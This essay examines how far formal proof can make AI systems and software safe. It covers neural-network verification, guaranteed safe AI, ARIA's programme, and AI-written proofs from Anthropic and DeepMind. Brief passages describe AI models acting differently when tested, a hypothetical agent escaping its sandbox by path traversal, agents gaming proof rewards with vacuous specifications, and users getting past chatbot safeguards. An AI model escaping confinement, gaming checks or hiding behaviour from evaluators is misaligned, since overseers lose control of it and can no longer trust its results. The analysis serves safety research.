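Gradual harm can still lead to rules if someone counts the cases, as the FDA did with medical device recalls. AI has no comparable record yet. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* finds that existing reports rely largely on public information, which leaves out useful evidence such as an agent's recorded reasoning. Amodei proposes a duty to disclose serious incidents, which would help, but many of the harms to chatbot users might not meet the definition of a serious incident.

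## Which AI failures a proof could have prevented

A duty to report harm can work with a loose definition of harm, because a person judges each case. A proof needs a definition exact enough for a computer to apply. The older failures had requirements of that kind:

| Failure | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Pentium | Each digit keeps *r* between −8/3 and 8/3 |
| Ariane 5 | The horizontal bias fits in 16 bits |
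| The DAO | The contract holds at least as much ether as it owes |
| Wenzhou | No signal lets a train onto track that may be occupied |

Engineers could have written each of these down before the failure, even if nobody did so for The DAO, because every term is a number or a state that a model of the system can contain. For a chatbot, the corresponding requirement might be that, for every prompt *p* and every answer *a* it could give,

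¬Harmful(*p*, *a*)

Nobody can say exactly what "Harmful" means in this formula. The maximum safe dose of a painkiller is useful to the parent of a feverish child and dangerous to somebody planning an overdose, and both might type the same question. Whether the answer does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next, which can't be determined from the text. A developer can replace "Harmful" with something a computer can evaluate, such as a list of forbidden phrases or a second AI model's classification, but then the proof shows only that the answers pass that test.

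### Proving bounds on a network's output

A neural network computes its output by multiplying the input numbers by weights, adding the results and passing the sums through simple functions. The weights don't correspond to rules that anyone wrote, but the network is still a mathematical function, so a verifier can prove that every input in a stated range produces an output in a stated range.

Take a tiny network that helps steer a car. The input *x* is the car's distance from the centre of its lane in metres, negative on the left and positive on the right. The output *y* is the size of the steering correction in degrees:

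*h*₁ = max(0, *x*)

*h*₂ = max(0, −*x*)

*y* = 3*h*₁ + 2*h*₂

The requirement is that *y* stays below 4 whenever the car is within a metre of the centre. A verifier can follow ranges through the network, much as abstract interpretation would have done for Ariane 5:

| Range of *x* | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *y* | Is *y* always below 4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 5 | not proved |
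| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | yes |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 3 | yes |

The 5 in the first row is a false alarm, because it would require *h*₁ and *h*₂ to both equal 1, which would put the car on both sides of the lane at once. Splitting the range at zero removes the false alarm, and the proof is complete because the two halves cover every permitted input. If the requirement were that *y* stays below 2.5, the verifier could return *x* = 1 as a counterexample.

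The best verifiers work roughly this way but use better methods to calculate the ranges. Each unit like *h*₁ whose input could be positive or negative may need another split, so 300 such units could require 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. The tools are useful only because tighter ranges make most of the splits unnecessary.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how far this has come. The table gives some results of the winning tool, α,β-CROWN:

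| Network | Weights and other parameters | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft on turns to avoid collisions | 13,000 in each of 45 networks | Advice meets a stated condition over a range of flight positions | 139 proved, 47 refuted |
| safeNLP, a filter for messages to chatbots | 4,000 | Variants of a sentence all get the right label | 418 proved, 662 refuted |
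| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 | Tiny changes to an image don't change its label | 123 of 200 proved |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The same, for changes to one pixel or up to all of them | 18 of 18 proved |

When researchers first tried the ACAS Xu problems, some took days and others never finished. Three tools have now solved all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per problem. The competition has also grown. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 8 teams, and a year later there were 13 tools. But no network in the 2026 competition was larger than VGG-16, whose problems date from 2022.

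Transformers matter more here because language models are transformers. Their operations are also harder to bound. The competition's transformers were deliberately small and labelled only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. Another tool, ACT, reported proving all 200 transformer properties. That result needs caution, because the organisers penalised ACT for ten answers on other problems, and the people who prepared the transformer set had removed most of the false properties that might have exposed a faulty tool.

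The safeNLP filter comes closest to the chatbot problem. A language model converts a sentence and many rewordings of it into points in a 30-dimensional space. The verifier draws a box around those points and tries to prove that the filter gives every point in the box the right label. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the points, or rewordings that fall outside the box.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too big to verify. He adds that proofs which treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact are irrelevant to the real model. He is right about size, at least for proofs that analyse the weights. His claim about rounding is too strong for small networks with a wide safety margin, because no plausible rounding error would raise the steering correction from 3 to 4. Rounding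 matters more near a limit, and Ladner and colleagues had to adopt special rules for counterexamples whose validity depended on it.

Researchers have avoided the size problem by running a language model instead of analysing its weights. The model produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that extends the most likely beginnings into complete answers and tests each one. If the acceptable answers it has checked so far have a total probability of 0.70 and the unacceptable ones have a total of 0.05, the other 0.25 belongs to answers it hasn't checked. The chance of an acceptable answer is then certainly between 0.70 and 0.95, and this range narrows as the tool checks more answers.

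Wadhwa and colleagues applied this to five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, testing for leaked private data, insecure code and toxic language. Each result covers only one prompt, though, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens. The researchers also sampled prompts from a set of adversarial instructions and concluded, with 95% confidence, that for every model and task at least 42% were risky. They acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so their guarantees depend on the test they choose.

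*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) calculates a lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt. A classifier or a human moderator decides what is harmful. As Wadhwa and colleagues point out, such a bound can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe.

### The model, its confinement and its code

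Engineers can also try to verify the software around a model, or the code that a model writes. The three targets allow very different proofs:

| Target | Could be proved | Could not be proved |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model | For inputs in a stated range, the output stays within stated limits | It never gives harmful advice |
| The software that confines it and grants its permissions | An agent can't open a file without permission | No permitted action ever harms anyone |
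| The code it writes | The program never reads outside its own memory | The program does what its users need |

A proof about confinement has a large advantage, because it doesn't depend on how the model works. Suppose every action an agent requests has to pass through a gate. For each request *q*, the engineer must prove that

gate allows *q* ⇒ *q* is on the agent's list of permissions

The proof covers every possible request, so it holds whether the requests come from a small model, a very large one or a human attacker. Switching to a more capable model doesn't make the proof harder.

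Someone still has to write the list. If an agent is allowed to query another company's database, a series of ordinary queries might trigger an unknown bug there. To rule that out, engineers would need a model of that company's software and of everything else the agent could reach.

A proof about a program is equally valid whether a person or a model wrote the code, and AI systems can increasingly write the proofs too. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to produce verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for making AI itself safe. He expects conventional programs to remain worse than machine learning at many tasks. He also notes that anyone can turn an AI tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer.

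Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, wants to turn some trained models into code that can be verified. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, he gives what he calls a toy example: training a network to add numbers, automatically extracting the algorithm as a Python program, and proving that the program adds any numbers correctly. Extracting the program avoids the problem of analysing the network's weights. The example doesn't address the problem of defining harm, because addition already has an exact definition.

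### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want more than any of these proofs provides: a guarantee about an AI system's effects on the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out the approach. Their argument depends on five premises:

1. AI systems that could do as much damage as aircraft or nuclear plants should meet standards at least as strict.
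2. Tests alone can't show that a system meets them.
3. A *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings, can cover every effect that matters for safety.
4. A *safety specification* can state which of those effects are acceptable.
5. A *verifier* can prove that the system meets the specification in the world model, or put a limit on the chance that it doesn't.

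In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson (2024) object to the last three premises. The case against relying on tests is fairly strong. A model might recognise a test and behave differently during it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridges in the 1870s, about a quarter of which collapsed within a decade, before engineers had better theory.

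The world model is the most disputed part. Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the proof covered bugs in the program, not the landing itself. He cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software, so perfect software would leave the other 80%.

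He expects biology to be much harder. He thinks that proving a DNA-making machine can't produce anything harmful would require simulating human bodies, each with some 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Even with a good enough simulation, researchers would lack the measurements to start it.

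Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody must still show that it matches reality. A simple calculation supports him. Let *ε* be the proven limit on the chance of harm if the world model is right, and *δ* the chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters. Then

chance of harm ≤ *ε* + *δ*

If a proof limits the chance of failure to one in a million (*ε*), but there is a 1% chance that the model it relies on has a serious gap (*δ*), the overall limit is still about 1%. More proof work reduces only *ε*, so reducing *δ* requires better science and more observation.

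Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, replied to Dickson that engineers can design new systems to be verifiable, so they don't have to verify existing ones. Engineers already have models and design rules that produce long-lasting bridges, and a proof would let anyone check that a design follows the rules. However, the rules work partly because the designers want the bridge to stand, and a powerful AI system searching for a design that obeys every rule and still collapses might well find one.

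Another reader accused Dickson of attacking a broader claim than Tegmark and Omohundro had made. Their examples include a DNA machine that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, a program can compare each order with the list, and engineers can prove that the comparison works. This proof doesn't require simulating bodies, but a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list would still pass the check.

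Several groups hope to learn world models from data instead of writing them by hand. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes models with measurable error that agents can refine through experience and verifiers can analyse. In the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) warns that accurate predictions alone don't make such a model safe, because mistakes in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions.

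Guaranteed safe AI is therefore most convincing where the surroundings are simple and the forbidden outcome can be defined exactly, as with a computer network or an electrical substation, and least convincing for a general-purpose assistant that talks to millions of people. Dickson's fifth objection applies even in the simple cases: a user who receives a proof about an online chatbot can't tell whether the proof covers the system they are talking to.

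### How Britain's programme changed course

Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, is the best-funded test of these ideas described here. It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and runs until the end of 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Success would help persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

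ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) explained why the agency had cancelled a planned competition to train specialised AI for this work. General models were improving so fast that Dalrymple expected them to gain most of the necessary skills anyway. He has since become a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann now directs the programme (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*).

In *Safeguarded AI*, her programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann reports that £18 million intended for the cancelled work went to tools that AI agents can use to write and check proofs. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure.

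The thesis presents these demonstrations as something the programme still has to produce, so the programme's main results by then were funding decisions and a change of direction. The change is still informative, because people who believed in guarantees about AI's effects on the world decided to start with software, where exact requirements are easier to write. They also had a precedent in HACMS, an American defence research programme. There, verified components such as seL4, the small core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by hired testers, including on a helicopter that could carry a crew.

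### Four hypothetical failures

Suppose an agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that lets it open any file whose address begins with "/agent7/". The agent escapes by requesting "/agent7/../agent8/notes", in which the two dots mean "go up one folder", and reads another agent's notes. An attempt to prove that the agent can open only files in its own folder would fail at this check, because the sandbox checks how the address begins and not where it leads.

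A developer could plausibly respond by investing in proof, because the requirement is exact, the developer controls the software, and thousands of agents may depend on the same few checks. Amazon's engineers have already proved key properties of Firecracker, which does a similar job. A proof wouldn't help if the developer had granted too many permissions or the hardware leaked data. And if the agents don't need the internet, disconnecting them is a much easier way to protect other companies, so a developer would probably do that first. The case for proof is stronger when agents need some outside access to be useful.

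Suppose a chatbot contributes to a user's death. Engineers could prove that whenever a classifier flags a message as suicidal, the program stops the conversation and shows a helpline. But if 1,000 messages come from people in danger and the classifier recognises 900, the proof guarantees that response to those 900 and does nothing for the other 100. It also can't establish that the response helps. A company would have better reasons to spend money on clinical advice, age limits, human review and testing with realistic conversations than on proof, though proof could make the classifier more resistant to small changes in wording.

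If thieves copy a model's weights, the developer can't get every copy back, so prevention is very important. The developer could set an exact limit on how much data can leave the servers that hold the weights. Suppose the weights take up a terabyte and the servers can send out at most a gigabyte a day, which is roughly a billion characters of plain text. Stealing the weights over that connection would take at least 1,000 days. Engineers could prove that no sequence of requests exceeds the limit, and could use existing verified encryption.

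The proof would not stop an authorised employee from walking out with a disk, or a thief from using stolen credentials to raise the limit. A popular service might also need to send far more than a gigabyte a day. Proof is therefore a reasonable investment for the few programs that control access to the weights, but most of the money should probably go to physical security, credentials and checks on staff.

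In the last case, a hospital patient receives an overdose from an infusion pump after an AI agent rewrites part of its software. The new code sometimes registers one key press twice. If the maximum rate for the drug is 50 millilitres an hour, engineers could prove that the pump never exceeds 50. The pump then couldn't deliver 200 when the nurse entered 20, but it could still deliver 22 when the nurse entered 2. To rule that out, the engineers would also need to prove that each key press enters exactly one digit, though neither proof would show whether the nurse chose the right drug.

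Technically, this failure is at least as well suited to proof as the sandbox is, and Ammann lists medical-device controllers among the possible applications of her programme's tools. But device makers have had exact requirements of this kind for decades and have seldom proved that their code meets them, because regulators accept tests. An AI-related death might change that if a regulator or a large group of hospitals refused to accept AI-written code without proof. They would also have to decide who writes the specification. Ammann expects people's trust to rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as AI systems produce more of the proofs. If the agent that wrote the pump's code also wrote its specification and left out the rule about key presses, the patient would still receive the overdose even though the proof had succeeded.

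## Cheaper proof and adoption ahead of failure, 2025 and 2026

If an AI agent can write a proof along with the code, a company may be willing to pay for the proof without a disaster to persuade it. Under the rule for when proof pays, a company becomes more likely to choose proof when a disaster raises its estimate of the risk or the loss, or when the price of proof falls.

The usual example of how much verification used to cost is seL4, the operating system core that withstood hired attackers in the HACMS programme. Kleppmann (2025) reports in *Prediction* that, as of 2009, verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of C had taken researchers 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is 23 lines of proof and half a day's work for each line of C. At the $300,000 per person-year assumed earlier for Intel, each line cost about $690 to verify.

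### 123 libraries in a few weeks

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a joint project with a company called Theorem. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes turning existing tests into proofs. All the libraries are in OSS-Fuzz, the free service that Google launched because of Heartbleed. Each has one or more fuzz targets, small programs that pass an input to the library so that a fuzzer can see whether it crashes. The fuzzer tries as many inputs as it can, whereas Claude had to prove the result for all of them:

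size of *x* < 64 MB ⇒ the program exits normally on input *x*

"Exits normally" rules out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions, which are checks that programmers write into their code.

Claude's no-crash proofs took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), and the core of the theorem prover Rocq checked every line. OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) says that Claude also found hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One of the errors was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

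Heartbleed therefore contributed to these proofs, though indirectly and after twelve years, because the tests that people wrote for OSS-Fuzz gave Claude its specifications.

A compression library that lost half of every file without crashing could still meet such a specification. The proofs also cover only the code that a fuzz target reaches. They assume a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor, which few personal computers use, and they exclude faulty hardware and any code that a program loads while running.

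Claude proved more in two cases. It showed that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression library follows the published standard for the format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it matched a formal description of how Python behaves. That description could have been wrong, so the researchers ran 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and OpenNET reports that the differences were known edge cases.

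Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes similarly fast work in mathematics:

| Project | What it proved | Lines of proof | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, 2009 | The code does exactly what its specification requires | 200,000 | 20 person-years |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, September 2026 | A theorem first proved in the 1990s | 13 million | 11 days |
| 123 libraries, October 2026 | No crashes on inputs under 64 MB | 180 million | A few weeks |

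At seL4's rate, 180 million lines of proof would have taken 18,000 person-years. That exaggerates the saving, because it is easier to prove that a program never crashes than that it does everything right. Claude's proofs are also about individual machine instructions, which probably makes them longer than proofs about C. And the calendar time doesn't measure how much computing the project used. The $466.99 cost of the earlier AI-written proofs of a Signal library is still one of the few figures available in dollars.

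### Proofs about the code that runs

In November Google DeepMind announced proofs about how Signal protects messages. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI agent writes the specification with guidance from people, and other agents then search for proofs. The system accepts a proof only if it establishes the specification people approved, so an agent can't succeed by weakening the requirement.

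The proofs show, for example, that someone who steals the current keys can't use them to read earlier messages. They apply to the machine code for ARM processors, the kind in most phones, so a compiler error could not undermine them. Chaudhuri and colleagues count about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that people have to trust. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, the company's announcement by Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), gives only "over three million" lines, so such counts are at best a rough guide to the effort. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the proofs cover a small program for one-to-one messaging, not Signal's whole library.

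The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 have extended this kind of work to x86, the processor type in most servers and many personal computers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete Linux program, including the standard C library built into it. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind.

Small teams can do such work too. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one formal methods specialist used ordinary consumer AI subscriptions to build a verified system in five weeks, from an application down to a chip design. The paper doesn't claim that other people would get the same result.

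### Kleppmann's forecast

In December 2025, before any of these results, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would make formal verification mainstream. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Most companies skip proof because it costs them more than the bugs it would prevent, partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs.
2. AI will make proofs far cheaper. It doesn't matter if a model sometimes writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model can try again.
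3. AI-written code makes proof more valuable, because a proof could replace human review of the code.
4. The precision of proof makes up for the unreliability of language models.
5. So formal verification will probably go mainstream "in the foreseeable future", and the last obstacle will be culture, not technology.

The first premise fits the older cases well, but it also weakens the forecast. If users bear most of the loss, as CrowdStrike's customers did, a vendor may do nothing even when proof is cheap.

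The second premise has held up best. Galois, a company that does formal verification for clients, describes its first attempt at theorem proving with Claude in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*. It found the model surprisingly good but in need of a human "project manager". By September 2026 Claude could work on Fermat's Last Theorem largely on its own.

The third is less certain. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* supports it, arguing that software development at AI speed is usable only with machine-checked proof. But developers could replace human review with more tests or a second AI model, and either would usually be easier than writing a formal specification.

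The fourth is true only of what the specification covers. No one could prove Kleppmann's conclusion wrong, because "the foreseeable future" is too vague.

### Somebody still has to write the specification

Kleppmann accepts that people will still have to decide what to prove, but thinks this is much quicker than writing proofs by hand. AI could help by translating between ordinary and formal language, and he considers the risk of translation errors manageable.

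Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, are more worried. They give an example in which an AI translator received a deliberately wrong piece of algebra:

3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51

The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The translator wrote the claim in formal language but restricted *x* to natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). No natural number gives 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption is impossible, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption. The false claim therefore had a valid proof. Rewarding an agent for finished proofs gives it an incentive to produce statements like this.

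Software has the same problem. When researchers asked Claude to write a formal model of a particular program that keeps several servers in agreement, it produced something close to the textbook version of the method. The model passed its checks but had little to do with the actual program. Across leading AI systems, formal models of this kind had nearly 100% correct syntax but matched the real code only about 46% of the time. In another test, the proof checker accepted 89.5% of an agent's formal statements, but only 60.5% of all its statements meant what they should.

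Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells formal verification. Their warning discourages customers from relying on AI alone, but it also advertises the company's expertise. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents, provides independent support. It finds that AI translations into formal language usually have correct grammar but often the wrong meaning, which risks "false assurance".

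The two large projects of autumn 2026 limited this risk in different ways. Anthropic started from tests that people had already written, and DeepMind had people approve the specification. Neither approach would help much with a new program whose purpose nobody has written down, though writing a formal model of such a program can still expose bugs. Tolmach and Klaus mention that the head of Claude Code at Anthropic had an AI model formalise one of the company's software kits, which led to 16 sets of fixes. They call the result good news, but it doesn't show that the remaining code is correct.

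### Large programs and slow organisations

The essay *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* argues that proof gets disproportionately harder as programs grow. The limited data suggest that specifications grow in line with the code, but that proofs grow with the square of the specification. If seL4 took 20 person-years for about 10,000 lines, a program of *n* lines would take

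20 × (*n* / 10,000)² person-years

The table applies this formula and shows how much AI might help if it made the work 10 or 100 times faster:

| Lines of code | Person-years without AI | 10 times faster | 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 20 |
| 1 million | 200,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| 40 million, about the size of Linux | 320 million | 32 million | 3.2 million |

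A hundredfold improvement therefore allows a program only ten times as large for the same effort. But the formula depends heavily on seL4. Engineers can also partly avoid the problem by verifying pieces separately. Ten independent programs of 10,000 lines would take 200 person-years, a tenth of the effort for one program of 100,000 lines. The 123 libraries are a collection of this kind. An operating system or a web browser is harder to divide because its parts depend on one another.

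The essay predicted that, without a major effort, AI would speed up verification by 3 to 10 times over the next few years. That now looks too cautious. Claude has since verified the Linux kernel's version of zlib, one of the targets the essay suggested, although that version is smaller than the full library.

Cheaper proof doesn't remove the other obstacles the essay lists. People may not use verified code even when it exists. Software written for OpenSSL, for example, would have to be rewritten to use miTLS, the verified alternative that preceded Project Everest. Operators of critical infrastructure can be reluctant to install even urgent security patches. The maintainers of a free library do most of the work for a proof that benefits everyone who uses the library.

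Anthropic's approach avoids some of these problems because it works on the compiled code of existing libraries. Nobody has to switch to a different product, though maintainers have to accept fixes for the bugs that Claude finds. Anthropic also did the work itself, which settled the question of who pays, at least once. But verification has not become routine. In May 2026, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, a thesis on AI-written proofs, still described it as rare in production systems.

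### Attacks as a reason for proof

AI also increases the danger that proof might prevent. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers combine cheap AI models with programs originally made to test an organisation's defences. These programs search more thoroughly than people and cost little to run, but the weaknesses they exploit aren't new. The NCSC's examples include a forgotten key and an unprotected connection between programs, and it believes good security practice could prevent nearly everything it has seen.

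Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* points out that Mozilla used AI to find and fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Attackers can also use AI to find bugs, and they need only one good one, so defenders have to find them all.

A simple example supports Galois. Suppose a program has 100 exploitable bugs and the defenders find and fix 95. If an attacker has an even chance of finding each of the other five, the chance of finding at least one is

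1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97

The chance would be lower if the attacker used the same AI model as the defenders and overlooked the same bugs. A proof that the program contains no bugs of a certain kind would rule out even those that neither side can find.

People also struggle to keep up with what AI finds. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that its models identified over 29,000 possible vulnerabilities in six months, and that people had been able to review about 6,000 of them. At that pace, reviewing the rest would take nearly two more years, even if the models found nothing else. Some of the 29,000 may be false alarms, and better AI could help with the reviewing. Patching has also sped up. Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports that Linux developers patched more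 than a thousand kernel vulnerabilities in one month.

The NCSC and Galois are largely addressing different audiences. A hospital can remove old passwords and install updates, but it has to leave proofs about its operating system to the company that wrote it. For now the NCSC's advice addresses most of the attacks organisations report, and a proof about a program wouldn't help if somebody had left its key in public view. As organisations correct these simpler mistakes, attackers may turn more often to unknown bugs in widely used software, where proof would help more.

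That may happen soon. The NCSC returned to the subject on 1 December in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two AI models completed the hardest hacking exercise that Britain's AI Security Institute had built. The exercise contained no deliberately planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Even then, the NCSC's main advice was to connect fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours.

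### Who is paying, and why

Several organisations put money or effort into proof during 2025 and 2026. Their stated reasons are mostly a danger they foresee and a price that has fallen:

| Who | What they did | Danger they want to reduce | Why now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Theorem | Proofs for 123 libraries | AI that finds and exploits bugs | AI can write the proofs |
| Google DeepMind | Proofs about Signal | Bugs that testing and bug-hunting miss | AI can write the proofs |
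| ARIA, the British research funder | Moved £18 million to tools for AI-written proofs | Harm from advanced AI, starting with cybersecurity | General AI models improved quickly |

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the field, ranks formal verification ninth in importance and gives the same two reasons for it: AI agents may act in ways people can't fully monitor, and AI could finally make verified software practical on a large scale.

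Investors are also funding formal verification. Kim (2026), in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*, reports on a company founded in early 2026 that is building tools to check code and produce proofs for other people to inspect. &Truth described its backers as leaders in AI safety and venture capital but didn't name them. Sequent, a London company, raised $2.2 million for an AI tool that searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules. Its backers include the investment firm of Jaan Tallinn, who led an early funding round for Anthropic, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*.

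Many of the people promoting proof have something to sell. Galois, Theorem and Runtime Verification sell formal verification, and Anthropic and Google sell the models that write the proofs. This is a reason to be careful about forecasts of demand. It doesn't make their results wrong, and a computer can check a proof whoever paid for it. The NCSC, which doesn't sell verification, concentrated on simpler measures in its advice in November and December.

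Investment shows only what people expect customers to want. A stronger sign of adoption would be a buyer or insurer refusing to accept certain software without a proof, as RATP did for Line 14 of the Paris metro.

The 123 libraries will be an early test of whether cheap proof becomes routine, because their maintainers keep changing the code. If somebody pays for AI agents to update the proofs with each release, the proofs could become part of ordinary maintenance, like those that Intel's Core i7 team reran every week. Otherwise, they will apply only to old versions that fewer and fewer people use.
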